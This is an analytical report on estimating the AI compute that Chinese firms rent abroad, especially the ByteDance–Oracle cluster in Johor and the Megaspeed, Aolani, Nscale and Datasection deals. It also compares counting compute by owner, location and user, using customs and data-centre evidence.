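Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He mentioned separately that one cluster ByteDance uses with Oracle might reach 250,000. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a year's additions and the second is the size of a whole site. Even so, a single rented cluster could be more than three-quarters as large as everything he expected China to acquire that year. Rented compute on that scale should be reported next to the ownership figure whenever someone quotes that figure, rather than in a footnote.

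Listing owned and rented chips separately works well for most purposes. It shows how much compute Chinese companies can use and how much of that depends on foreign operators, and it keeps the better evidence on chip sales apart from the much rougher evidence on rentals. Anyone who adds the two lines together to compare countries has to subtract the rented chips from the operators' countries to avoid counting them twice. With a world stock of about 20 million H100e, every 200,000 H100e of rented chips moves one percentage point of that stock from the operators' countries to China.

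## The case for counting machines where they stand

Many of the machines that Chinese companies rent are in Malaysia, but the country barely appears in a count by owner or by user. A count by location assigns those machines to Malaysia. The reasoning is that a data centre depends on its host country for land, electricity and permission to operate, whoever owns or rents the chips. The host government can tax the site, inspect it, cut its power or, in an extreme case, seize the hardware. Outsiders can also observe shipments and buildings more easily than rental contracts.

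### What a host government can do

Malaysia has already used some of these powers. In March 2025 its trade minister said the United States had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, and the government planned tighter rules (Fortune, 2025). That July it began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through Malaysia to another country, according to the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce (2025). An operator therefore needs Malaysia's consent to export these chips from Johor, even if the operator and its tenant are both foreign.

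These powers cover the machines but not what a tenant makes with them. In 2025 Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia servers there, and planned to take the models back to China. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the Malaysian trade ministry had begun checking whether they had broken domestic law. The ministry could investigate because the servers were in Malaysia, but it could do little about a model already in China.

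Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish where a company is headquartered from where production or operations take place. In their map of the AI supply chain, companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four through its territory. Liu and Turobov argue that a government's options depend on which kind of connection it has, and that neither kind alone establishes control. Malaysia, for instance, could close a data centre in Johor but has no say in which models the tenant trains there.

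US policy debates also count compute by location. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set chip quotas for many countries, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, illustrates America's lead by noting that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Location is clearly the right basis for questions about power grids or about which government could switch a cluster off.

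### How customs records become national shares

The most recent location count is the AI Chip Imports explorer, an online database that Epoch AI launched in October 2026. It relies on the fact that nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report). Most must then cross a border to reach a data centre, and customs agencies record their type, value, and origin or destination. Chips that a country makes for itself never pass through customs, so Epoch AI adds data on domestic production.

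The accounting behind any count of this kind is

chips that stay in a country = imports + domestic production − exports.

Dividing the result by the world total gives the country's share. But customs forms give dollar values under broad product codes, so an analyst has to judge how much of each category is AI hardware, and then how much computing power each dollar bought.

Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new computing power was 78%, according to 何. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, because many of its chips are less powerful. The average AI chip in China therefore has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

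That leaves about 18% of the computing power for all other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, Japan, the Gulf states and all of Europe. Epoch AI puts the world stock at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so 18% is about 3.6 million. This figure is rough because the import data cover a slightly different period, but it puts a useful limit on estimates of Chinese rentals. ChinaTalk's central estimate of remote access, roughly a million H100e, would be more than a quarter of all AI computing power outside the United States and China if none of it were in the United States. An estimate of three million for the same date would be hard to believe unless much of that capacity was in the United States or still on order.

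### Why China's share is 10% here and 5% by owner

Smuggled chips, which Epoch AI leaves out of its main ownership figures, probably explain most of the difference between the location figure of 10% and the owner count of just over 5%. Customs data can include some of these chips, since Chinese officials may record a server's arrival even when the exporting country has no record of its departure. Including smuggled chips raises the owner count to 8% to 9%, close to the location figure.

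The remaining gap could come partly from the difference between counting by location and counting by owner. Counting by location includes chips that foreign companies own and keep in China but excludes chips that Chinese companies own in Malaysia, and counting by owner does the opposite. The gap could also arise because the import figures run into 2026.

Offshore rentals account for none of the gap between the 5% and the 10%, because both counts exclude rented machines abroad, such as the chips Oracle owns in Johor, from China's total.

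### Buildings and megawatts

Counting data centres is a separate way to check where compute is located. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that by July 2026 Epoch AI had identified more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction. Together they represented about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power, though that percentage is rather imprecise because it includes unfinished sites. Three of the top 60 were in China.

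This method works less well where governments and companies publish little. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the United States about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset and China 15%. A Federal Reserve (2026) staff note pairs data on cluster locations with figures for AI-related imports, and treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound. Import figures also undercount compute in China, because they omit Huawei's domestic sales.

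*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, puts data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 GW in the United States and more than 24 GW in China. The rest of Asia-Pacific has about 15 GW; Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have about 14 GW; and Latin America has about 2 GW. SemiAnalysis tracks individual buildings, including more than 1,000 in China, where published estimates of national capacity had differed by a factor of 15.

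| What is counted | United States | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Capacity of all data centres, end of 2026 | 50% | 22% | 28% |

China does much better in the last row because that row covers all data centres, including those full of ordinary servers. At 70,000 H100s per 100 megawatts, 24 GW could power nearly 17 million H100s, several times what anyone thinks China has. Many Chinese data centres are also partly empty. The gigawatt figures are therefore a good guide to buildings and power supply but a poor one to AI chips. "The rest of Asia-Pacific" is also too broad to show much about Malaysia.

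Everlyn and colleagues also forecast that the capacity Chinese hyperscalers lease overseas will double between 2026 and 2029 to almost 4 GW, which implies about 2 GW today. That figure leaves out the hundreds of thousands of processors these companies rent from Western clouds and includes co-location space, so it doesn't measure offshore rented compute.

### Chips that are only passing through

Customs data are least reliable for trading hubs, which make up much of the region that matters here. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), a compilation of international trade statistics, ranks Hong Kong and Singapore above the United States in raw import totals for 2023. These totals don't show how much AI hardware stays in either place, because much of what the two import goes on to other countries, and the chip category, worth $304 billion worldwide that year, covers processors and controllers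 of all kinds.

Company accounts can be even more misleading, because Nvidia reports revenue by the customer's billing location. Singapore accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue but only 1% to 2% of its shipments, according to Fortune. Customs records mostly avoid this problem because they follow the goods. But a server that lands in Singapore can continue by road to Johor, and whether it counts as Singaporean or Malaysian then depends on how well officials recorded the second trip.

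Malaysia's reported imports of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia makes, have grown quickly. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese data showing $6.45 billion imported in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. But reports based on the same Taiwanese trade agency's data can disagree. TrendForce puts Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 at $2.4 billion, while Tom's Hardware puts them at $1.87 billion, possibly because of product codes or revisions. The customs heading for computers also covers everything from laptops to AI servers.

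Some of the hardware that enters Malaysia leaves again for ordinary commercial reasons. Wiwynn, a Taiwanese server maker, has assembled server racks in Johor since 2023, and Supermicro's plant there can produce up to 5,000 a month, according to TrendForce. A processor can enter Johor as a component and leave inside a finished server. If an analyst counts the import but misses the export, or assigns the export to a category without AI hardware, Malaysia's total will be too high.

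Smuggling has the same effect. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. A count based on the Malaysian records would therefore place $3.2 billion of servers in Malaysia that the Chinese records place in China. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way.

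C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used six months of government records to trace 50 shipments of AI processors through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Some of those chips may be missing from Megaspeed's data centres, so the company's customs declarations are not enough to establish where they are now.

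Better tracking could eventually remove much of this uncertainty. US policymakers are increasingly interested in location verification, meaning methods for establishing a chip's physical location (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). A regulator with that information would not have to infer a chip's location from its last customs form, but would still need the operator's records to find out who was using it.

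### A Malaysian chip and a Malaysian AI developer

Even a perfect count of the machines in Malaysia would show little about the country's own AI developers. A start-up in Kuala Lumpur has no priority on a cluster in Johor that a Chinese company has reserved for five years, and it may have to rent from a data centre abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* includes the same caution about its own national shares, since customers can use many of the systems remotely.

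The host country gets tax revenue, some jobs and some bargaining power, and it has to supply the electricity. These are good reasons to report a total for Malaysia, but weak reasons to rank it above a country that has fewer machines and more companies able to train models on them.

### One cluster in three countries

If Oracle owns the chips in the Johor cluster that ByteDance uses, each of the three counts assigns the cluster to a different country. This is a problem only when someone combines totals from different counts.

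The table below shows a hypothetical world with only four clusters, including this one, and their sizes are invented. One of the others is a Malaysian site where Alibaba owns the servers.

| Cluster | Size (H100e) | Owner | Location | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's in Johor, rented by ByteDance | 100,000 | United States | Malaysia | China |
| Microsoft's in Texas, rented by OpenAI | 300,000 | United States | United States | United States |
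| Alibaba's own in Malaysia | 20,000 | China | Malaysia | China |
| Alibaba's own in Hangzhou | 50,000 | China | China | China |

The world total is 470,000 H100e whether counted by owner, location or user, because each count includes every cluster once. By owner, the United States has 400,000 and China 70,000. By location, the United States has 300,000, Malaysia 120,000 and China 50,000. By user, the United States has 300,000 and China 170,000.

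Suppose an analyst takes the American total from a count by owner and the Chinese total from a count by user. The sum is 400,000 + 170,000 = 570,000, which is 100,000 too high because both totals include the Oracle cluster. If the analyst instead takes the American total by location and the Chinese total by owner, the sum is 300,000 + 70,000 = 370,000. Neither total now includes the Oracle cluster, and nothing in the comparison shows that it is missing.

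The first mistake is easy to make with published figures. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e for China is about 14% of a world stock of 20 million. Comparing that share with the 71% that Epoch AI credits to the five largest American hyperscalers double-counts any chips that Chinese companies rent from those hyperscalers. Pairing the 72% American share in the import data with the 5% Chinese share in the ownership data would be the second mistake.

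A table with a row for each cluster and separate columns for owner, location and user avoids both errors. It also shows which compute is rented offshore. In the example, only the Oracle cluster has a non-Chinese owner, a location outside China and a Chinese user.

National totals cannot be turned back into such a table. Epoch AI publishes its user estimates separately from its ownership and import data, and even complete versions of all three would not show how many of Malaysia's chips are both American-owned and Chinese-used. They would only set limits, since Chinese companies cannot rent more computing power in Malaysia than the country has. King uses Malaysia's data-centre construction similarly, to gauge how much capacity Chinese customers could be renting there. Finding the actual amount requires evidence about individual deals, and where nobody knows the tenant, the user column should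 read "unknown".

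## Known rentals in Malaysia and the rest of Southeast Asia

The biggest rentals that reporters and analysts have found in the region are in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. ByteDance is the main tenant there. Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up INF Tech also have deals in Malaysia or Indonesia. The contracts are private, so most of the evidence comes from newspapers' unnamed sources, along with a few corporate filings and satellite images of the buildings.

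Nearly all the deals with a known chip type involve Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and the B300. ChinaTalk counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, and the conversions below use that ratio for every Blackwell chip unless otherwise noted.

### Why the business went to Johor

Singapore is a hub for global communications but has little spare land or power. In 2019, when data centres were using 7% of its electricity, it stopped approving new ones, according to *Notes on JB* (2026), a personal analysis by a resident of Kuala Lumpur. Developers who wanted to be near Singapore looked across the border to Johor. *Malaysia's Data Center Boom*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Johor could offer them land, water for cooling and electricity, mostly from coal. Officials also sped up permits. Building costs are lower there too, an executive at a cooling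 supplier says in Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*.

Being close to Singapore matters because tenants reach their chips over a network. US policy has probably increased Singapore's advantage. Asia Times reports that companies rerouted undersea cables planned for Hong Kong towards Singapore, Taiwan and the Philippines after the US government raised security concerns about data flowing to mainland China. The head of NTT Global Data Centers, one of the world's largest operators, told the outlet that most customers in the region would now rather be in or around Singapore than in Hong Kong.

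Chinese customers also had a familiar landlord in DayOne, which builds and lets data centres in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. DayOne began as the international arm of GDS, a large Chinese data-centre company that still owns 25% of it. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, a SemiAnalysis report (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025), credits DayOne with taking sites from nothing to full operation in under 12 months. Speed is valuable because expensive chips earn nothing until there is a building to run them in.

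Most of the data centre capacity reported for Malaysia does not exist yet. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country has approved 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts (MW). That is far more than the roughly 15,000 MW that SemiAnalysis expects in all of Asia-Pacific outside China at the end of 2026. Only 55 of the 117 were operating in November, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, Business Times, 2026). Johor's pipeline of 8,542 MW is also not yet available to customers, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*.

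Electricity contracts are an even weaker guide to the number of chips. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may contract for large amounts of power ahead of demand, with half of the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. They do this to lock in the price, which can be worth more to them than the penalty for not using the power.

Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all the investment it approved. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the total since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. American companies account for much of the construction, and some of the Chinese demand has little to do with AI, because Chinese internet companies also need ordinary servers for e-commerce and social media in the region.

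The boom has put pressure on local resources. A 500 MW site can use more electricity in a year than all of the roughly 250,000 households in Johor Bahru, the state's largest city, according to Fortune (2025). AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) reports that residents have protested against a complex at the state's southern tip, the first protests of their kind in Malaysia. The government has responded by limiting approvals for non-AI data centres while still giving AI projects priority, so local scarcity has done little so far to keep out the kind of facility that Chinese AI companies want.

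### ByteDance and Oracle in Johor

Two people told Gardizy, for *China's Nvidia Loophole*, that ByteDance's relationship with Oracle started in the United States, where ByteDance rented some of Nvidia's best chips. By June 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues thought ByteDance was Oracle's largest customer for AI chips. They think the partnership made Johor, together with Singapore and Batam, the world's second-largest AI data-centre hub.

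SemiAnalysis also forecast that the largest cluster the two companies share would reach 600 to 700 MW within a year, and possibly 2 GW by 2028. It tracks individual buildings, so the forecast is probably better than a guess. Its evidence on who uses the chips is weaker, because it reports only a widespread belief that most of Oracle's chips in Southeast Asia serve ByteDance.

Epoch AI's data on large AI sites are the best evidence of what has been built in Johor. Epoch AI lists DayOne's Nusajaya campus there as operational, with 473 MW of computing equipment, the equivalent of 584,000 H100s, and an estimated cost of $17.9 billion. Two buildings with 50 MW were running by the end of 2024, and four more looked complete in January 2026. The data also cover a second DayOne site in Johor, at Kempas.

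Nusajaya fits the forecasts quite well. Grunewald expected the ByteDance–Oracle cluster to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026, which is 575,000 to 625,000 H100e at 8 bits. Nusajaya's 473 MW is below SemiAnalysis's range, but it covers only the computing equipment, and cooling would bring the site's total closer to 600 MW. The link between Nusajaya and the shared cluster is an inference from DayOne's customer list, where ByteDance is by far the largest customer and Oracle is second.

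The chip count is also an estimate. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, then uses a model to convert that power into a number of chips. The result depends heavily on which chips the buildings contain. Epoch AI's figures imply 680 H100e per megawatt for the first two buildings but about 1,300 per megawatt for the rest of the site, so it must be assuming much newer hardware there. At 680 per megawatt, the whole campus would have only about 320,000 H100e.

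DayOne's own figures are also a reason for some caution. It reported 390 MW in service across Johor at the end of January 2026, less than the 473 MW Epoch AI now gives for Nusajaya alone, even though DayOne's total includes Kempas and an early phase of Nusajaya that Epoch AI leaves out. More buildings may have started up in the two months before Epoch AI's latest satellite image, or some may have looked finished before they were running.

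It is harder to tell how much of the computing power ByteDance uses at the site is rented. DayOne rents out buildings, and Oracle may have filled some of them with its own chips for ByteDance. But ByteDance also leases a lot of space directly from DayOne, and Asia Times reports that Chinese firms in the region both buy computing power and install their own server cabinets. The halls ByteDance leases could therefore contain its own servers, chips that belong to a smaller cloud company, or both. ByteDance would have needed a US licence to buy the best chips itself, which makes it more likely that any in those halls belong to someone else.

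So the 584,000 H100e is best read as an upper limit on what ByteDance rents through Oracle at this site. Oracle may also serve ByteDance from other sites in the region, including Kempas.

### ByteDance and Aolani Cloud

In March 2026, people familiar with the deal told the Wall Street Journal that Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian neocloud, planned to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia for ByteDance's research and development, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Each system is a rack of 72 chips, so the total is about 36,000 B200s, or about 90,000 H100e. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) calls the racks "GPUs", which, taken literally, would understate the number of chips by a factor of 72.

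Nvidia said it had no objection and that the deal complied with the export rules of the time, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026). A spokesperson for Aolani said it was then running about $100 million of hardware, which is 4% of the value of the planned cluster. At the deal's price of roughly $69,000 per chip, $100 million pays for about 1,400 B200s, or 3,600 H100e. The spokesperson did not say who was using them.

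Aolani planned to buy the systems from Aivres, which assembles servers around Nvidia's chips, and install 25 times as much hardware as it was running. It is unknown how much of it arrived before the US rule of November 2026. Chips that had not reached Malaysia by then need a licence, and Nvidia has since paused server shipments to the country.

Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes ByteDance as looking forward to using the cluster, so most of the 36,000 chips were still on order in March 2026.

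According to TechRepublic, the South China Morning Post reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if the United States allowed the sales to China. The Aolani cluster would cost less than a fifth of that.

### Alibaba and Megaspeed

Alibaba's best-documented rentals in Southeast Asia involve Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL, according to a New York Times report cited by Tan Ai Leng. Some details of the financing are public, but no chip count for Alibaba has been published.

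Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in the region. The figure, reported in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), comes from an unnamed person who spoke to Reuters. In return, Apex took some of the companies' assets as security. Corporate filings support part of this account. They show that Apex has a legal claim over Speedmatrix's assets, but not how large the claim is. Speedmatrix had assets of about 8.8 billion ringgit (roughly $2.2 billion) at the end of 2024, and the Financial Times reported that it had pledged its entire business to Apex.

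At the price per chip in the Aolani deal, $4.2 billion would buy about 60,000 B200s, equivalent to 150,000 H100s. This is only a rough indication of scale, because rent differs from a purchase price, the prepayment may cover only part of the contracts, and some of the money went to companies other than Megaspeed.

Reuters' source said that prepayments like this are common between data-centre companies and their customers. They make sense for a neocloud that has to buy billions of dollars of chips before it can collect any rent. They also make renting harder to distinguish from owning. Speedmatrix owns the machines on paper, but a Chinese company may have paid for many of them and has a claim on them if Speedmatrix fails to deliver. Alibaba is still a tenant by the definition used here, though an analyst who assigned chips to whoever bears the financial risk might disagree.

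On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that bars exporters from supplying the listed companies without a licence. Malaysia then decided to advise data centres not to host the listed companies or provide services to them. If YTL follows that advice, Alibaba will lose access to the machines Speedmatrix runs at YTL, regardless of where those machines are moved. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex a mistake and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

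### Megaspeed's missing chips

The 2026 blacklisting followed a dispute about where Megaspeed's chips are. The company became an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023, and US authorities opened an investigation in 2024. In June 2025 American and Singaporean officials inspected its Singapore operation, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company.

Press reports cover two separate suspicions about Megaspeed. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to its chips. US rules generally allowed such sales until November 2026. AFP's *Megaspeed* (2026) describes a US investigation into whether the company sent chips to Chinese customers while claiming to buy them for its Southeast Asian data centres.

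Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and that Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's data-centre hardware and found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, which Epoch AI values at $1.7 billion. Epoch AI converts these to about 111,000 H100e, assuming 80% of them are B200s.

The 86,000 chips that Nvidia found are good evidence that Megaspeed ran a real cloud business, and Alibaba's prepayment is good evidence that Megaspeed had at least one large Chinese customer. Those chips would come to 86,000 H100e if they were all of the H100 generation, or about 190,000 H100e if they had the same mix that Epoch AI assumes for the missing chips. Nobody has published how many of the 86,000 served Chinese tenants.

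Megaspeed may have sent the other 50,000 chips to China, but they could also be in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI includes them in its list of alleged diversions, where they make up nearly 40% of the computing power, but its model includes the possibility that none went to China. US and Singaporean investigators have not said publicly where the chips are. The Commerce Department's listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion, which is weaker than a finding that diversion took place.

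Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It has hired an American law firm to check its compliance with export controls and conduct what it calls a comprehensive census of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A published list of serial numbers and locations would answer most of the questions, though Megaspeed is paying for the review. AFP found the company's Singapore office locked and nearly deserted, which reveals little because its machines and technicians would be at data centres in other countries.

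A count of the chips Chinese companies use would include any of the missing 50,000 that those companies are using, whether in Johor or Shenzhen. But adding Epoch AI's smuggling estimate to a rental count that includes all 136,000 imported chips would count some or all of the missing 50,000 twice.

### Indonesia

INF Tech's rental is the smallest of the known deals and one of the best documented. The Shanghai start-up uses about 2,300 Blackwell chips that belong to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company. This is around 32 racks of 72 chips each, or 5,800 H100e. ChinaTalk treats the chip count as confirmed, so its model uses a narrower range for this site than for the larger clusters.

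Tencent's deal is newer and less certain. Tencent will get access to 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia through Nscale, a British neocloud, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarises the December 1 report and labels it a rumour because the sources are unnamed. The roughly $3 billion in the title covers all of Nscale's Chinese customers, including ByteDance, and there is no separate value for the Indonesian chips.

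The 6,000 chips amount to about 15,000 H100e if the number refers to individual processors. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that joins two of these processors to a general-purpose chip. If the Financial Times' sources were counting modules, the total would be 30,000 H100e. Most press reports count processors, so 15,000 is more likely.

The report came two weeks after the new US rule. It is unclear whether the chips had already arrived, so the deal counts as planned capacity for now.

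In March 2026, ByteDance was also in talks about further capacity in Indonesia, alongside the Aolani deal, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The talks may not have led to a contract, and the report did not include the number of chips.

### Thailand

In 2026 Thailand approved a ByteDance project to add servers for TikTok, with a total investment of 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion), according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. This is the biggest sum in the region, but it is probably not for a rental. The description suggests that ByteDance will own the servers, or at least pay for the facilities, whereas a tenant would normally just pay rent.

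The project is unlikely to consist mainly of advanced AI chips owned by ByteDance, because Chinese subsidiaries need a US licence to buy them. The money could instead pay for buildings, ordinary servers that store and deliver videos, or chips below the legal threshold. ByteDance could also have a foreign operator supply restricted chips, which would count as rented.

Wrongly counting this $24.8 billion investment as rented AI compute would greatly inflate the total. At the price per chip in the Aolani deal, it would buy almost 360,000 B200s, or about 890,000 H100e, which is nearly as much as ChinaTalk's central estimate for all remote access worldwide. The project should stay out of the total until there is evidence of what the chips are and who will own them.

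Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei also have cloud regions for AI in Thailand. They operate these regions and, as far as anyone has reported, sell computing power there to their own customers.

### How much is running

Chinese companies were still looking for more capacity just before the US rule came out. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) cites three people who said companies had asked overseas data centres about reserving Nvidia chips. One large Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to do so, and smaller AI labs were considering approaching the main providers in Southeast Asia. None of this adds to the total, but it suggests the known deals had not met demand.

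The former project manager who spoke to Mustaffa thought up to half of the capacity already contracted for future use in Southeast Asia might not go ahead. This is one person's guess, but lenders also seem worried. Yicai Global reports that a company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese clients recently tried to extend its loans, and the lenders delayed the decision.

In the table, "running" means that the machines are probably on, not that the tenant has the US licence it may now need. The 2028 figure for ByteDance and Oracle assumes that 2 GW would hold as many chips per megawatt as Epoch AI estimates for Nusajaya. The rows should not be added up, because several give only the size of a larger group of chips that includes the rented ones.

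| Tenant, operator and place | Running (H100e) | Planned or not known to be running (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Oracle, Johor | Unknown share of up to 584,000 at Nusajaya | Up to 2.5 million by 2028 | Satellite images and analysts' power estimates |
| ByteDance, Aolani, Malaysia | Unknown share of about 3,600 | 90,000 | Unnamed sources; statements by Nvidia and Aolani |
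| Alibaba, Megaspeed, Johor | Unknown share of 86,000 to 190,000 | No figure | Filings, press reports and Nvidia's site checks |
| INF Tech, Indosat, Indonesia | 5,800 | None reported | Chip count that ChinaTalk treats as confirmed |
| Tencent, Nscale, Indonesia | None confirmed | 15,000 | Unnamed sources |
| ByteDance's TikTok project, Thailand | Not counted | Not counted, as probably not rented | Thai government approval |

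## Known rentals in Japan, the Gulf, Europe and the Americas

The documented rentals outside Southeast Asia are much smaller than the ones in Johor, but the evidence for them is often better. Datasection, a Japanese operator, is listed on the Tokyo stock exchange, and Nscale, a British one, has applied to list in New York, so both have to publish information for investors, including chip counts and dates. Neither names its Chinese customer's parent company in those documents, so the names come from newspapers. Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent in the Gulf, Brazil or the United States.

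The conversions below again count every Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s unless otherwise noted.

### Tencent and Datasection in Osaka and Sydney

Tencent's $1.2 billion arrangement is with Datasection, which until recently sold data analytics and marketing services. In July 2025 Datasection (2025) announced that it had obtained 5,000 B200s for a cluster in Osaka. It was building the cluster at the request of a potential client, which it described only as one of the world's largest cloud service providers. In December Datasection announced another cluster in Sydney, with 10,000 B300s.

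These are the 15,000 chips in the press reports. Tan describes them all as B200s, but two-thirds are B300s, which are for Australia. The total is about 37,500 H100 equivalents (H100e) at 8-bit precision, whether or not all the chips are counted as B200s. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the Sydney chips alone would come to between 34,000 and 38,000 H100e.

The $1.2 billion is also the sum of two contracts. A news story reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC puts the Osaka contract at $406 million and the Sydney contract at $800 million, each for three years. It also describes the Sydney cluster as one that will use tens of thousands of B300s, which leaves some doubt about how many chips the $800 million pays for. The rent suggests 10,000. There are 26,280 hours in three years, so Osaka works out at

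$406 million ÷ (5,000 chips × 26,280 hours) = $3.09 per chip per hour.

Sydney comes to $3.04 with 10,000 chips. With 30,000 it would be about $1, which is implausibly cheap for newer hardware.

Datasection paid $272 million for the Osaka chips, so the rent covers their price in about two years, before the cost of power, staff and space. After the third year, Datasection can rent them to someone else. That commitment is shorter than the five to seven years Tan reports for Southeast Asia. If chips are counted by user, these might have to come out of China's total as early as 2028.

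### What Datasection confirms

Datasection has no direct contract with the cloud company. Its *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026) describes an agreement entered "indirectly" through a business partner, NowNaw Japan. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) reports that NowNaw (spelled "NauNau" in the article) supplied ¥30.5 billion of Datasection's ¥33.6 billion in revenue in the year to March 2026.

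Datasection confirms the chips, the sites, the intermediary and the customer's size, but not that the customer is Tencent or even Chinese. Its description of the customer as "one of the world's largest cloud service providers" would fit Alibaba or Microsoft just as well.

Unnamed sources identified Tencent as Datasection's customer. Barron's relied on a person who had learned of the connection through business dealings, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. The Financial Times has also identified Tencent as the biggest customer. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, responded "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site.

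Tencent has acknowledged that it uses advanced chips abroad. According to DIGITIMES's *騰訊：美國晶片限制影響模型訓練 短期海外可用高階算力減少* (2026), it told investors in November 2026 that tighter US limits would reduce the high-end computing power available to it overseas in the short term. This is consistent with the newspapers' account of the Datasection deal, but also with Tencent renting only in Southeast Asia.

### How many of Datasection's chips are running

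The Osaka cluster probably started up in the autumn of 2025. The servers arrived in August, and Datasection began to book revenue from AI infrastructure in September. By October that revenue was about ¥4.5 billion ($29 million) a month, according to w.media. The Osaka contract should bring in only about $11 million a month, so Datasection was evidently earning money from something else too.

Datasection's forecast for the year to March 2027 is puzzling in the same way. The company expects ¥79.9 billion (about $516 million) from continuing its existing customer relationship and another ¥34.2 billion from its first Australian project. The two amounts seem to be separate, because together with the other projects they add up to nearly the whole forecast. At the Osaka price, $516 million would rent about 19,000 chips for a year.

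That is close to the 20,180 chips that w.media reports Datasection was operating in Japan, Australia and Thailand in May 2026. But the same article gives July 2026 as the planned start for Sydney, after late deliveries, and lists a cluster of 5,000 B200s in Bangkok as a highly probable future project. Datasection may already have been running chips at other sites, perhaps for other owners, or the 20,180 may include chips that were still on order. If all 20,180 were Blackwells serving Tencent, they would come to about 50,000 H100e. Only the 12,500 in Osaka have enough evidence to count as running, and they count as rented by Tencent only if the newspapers are right about the tenant.

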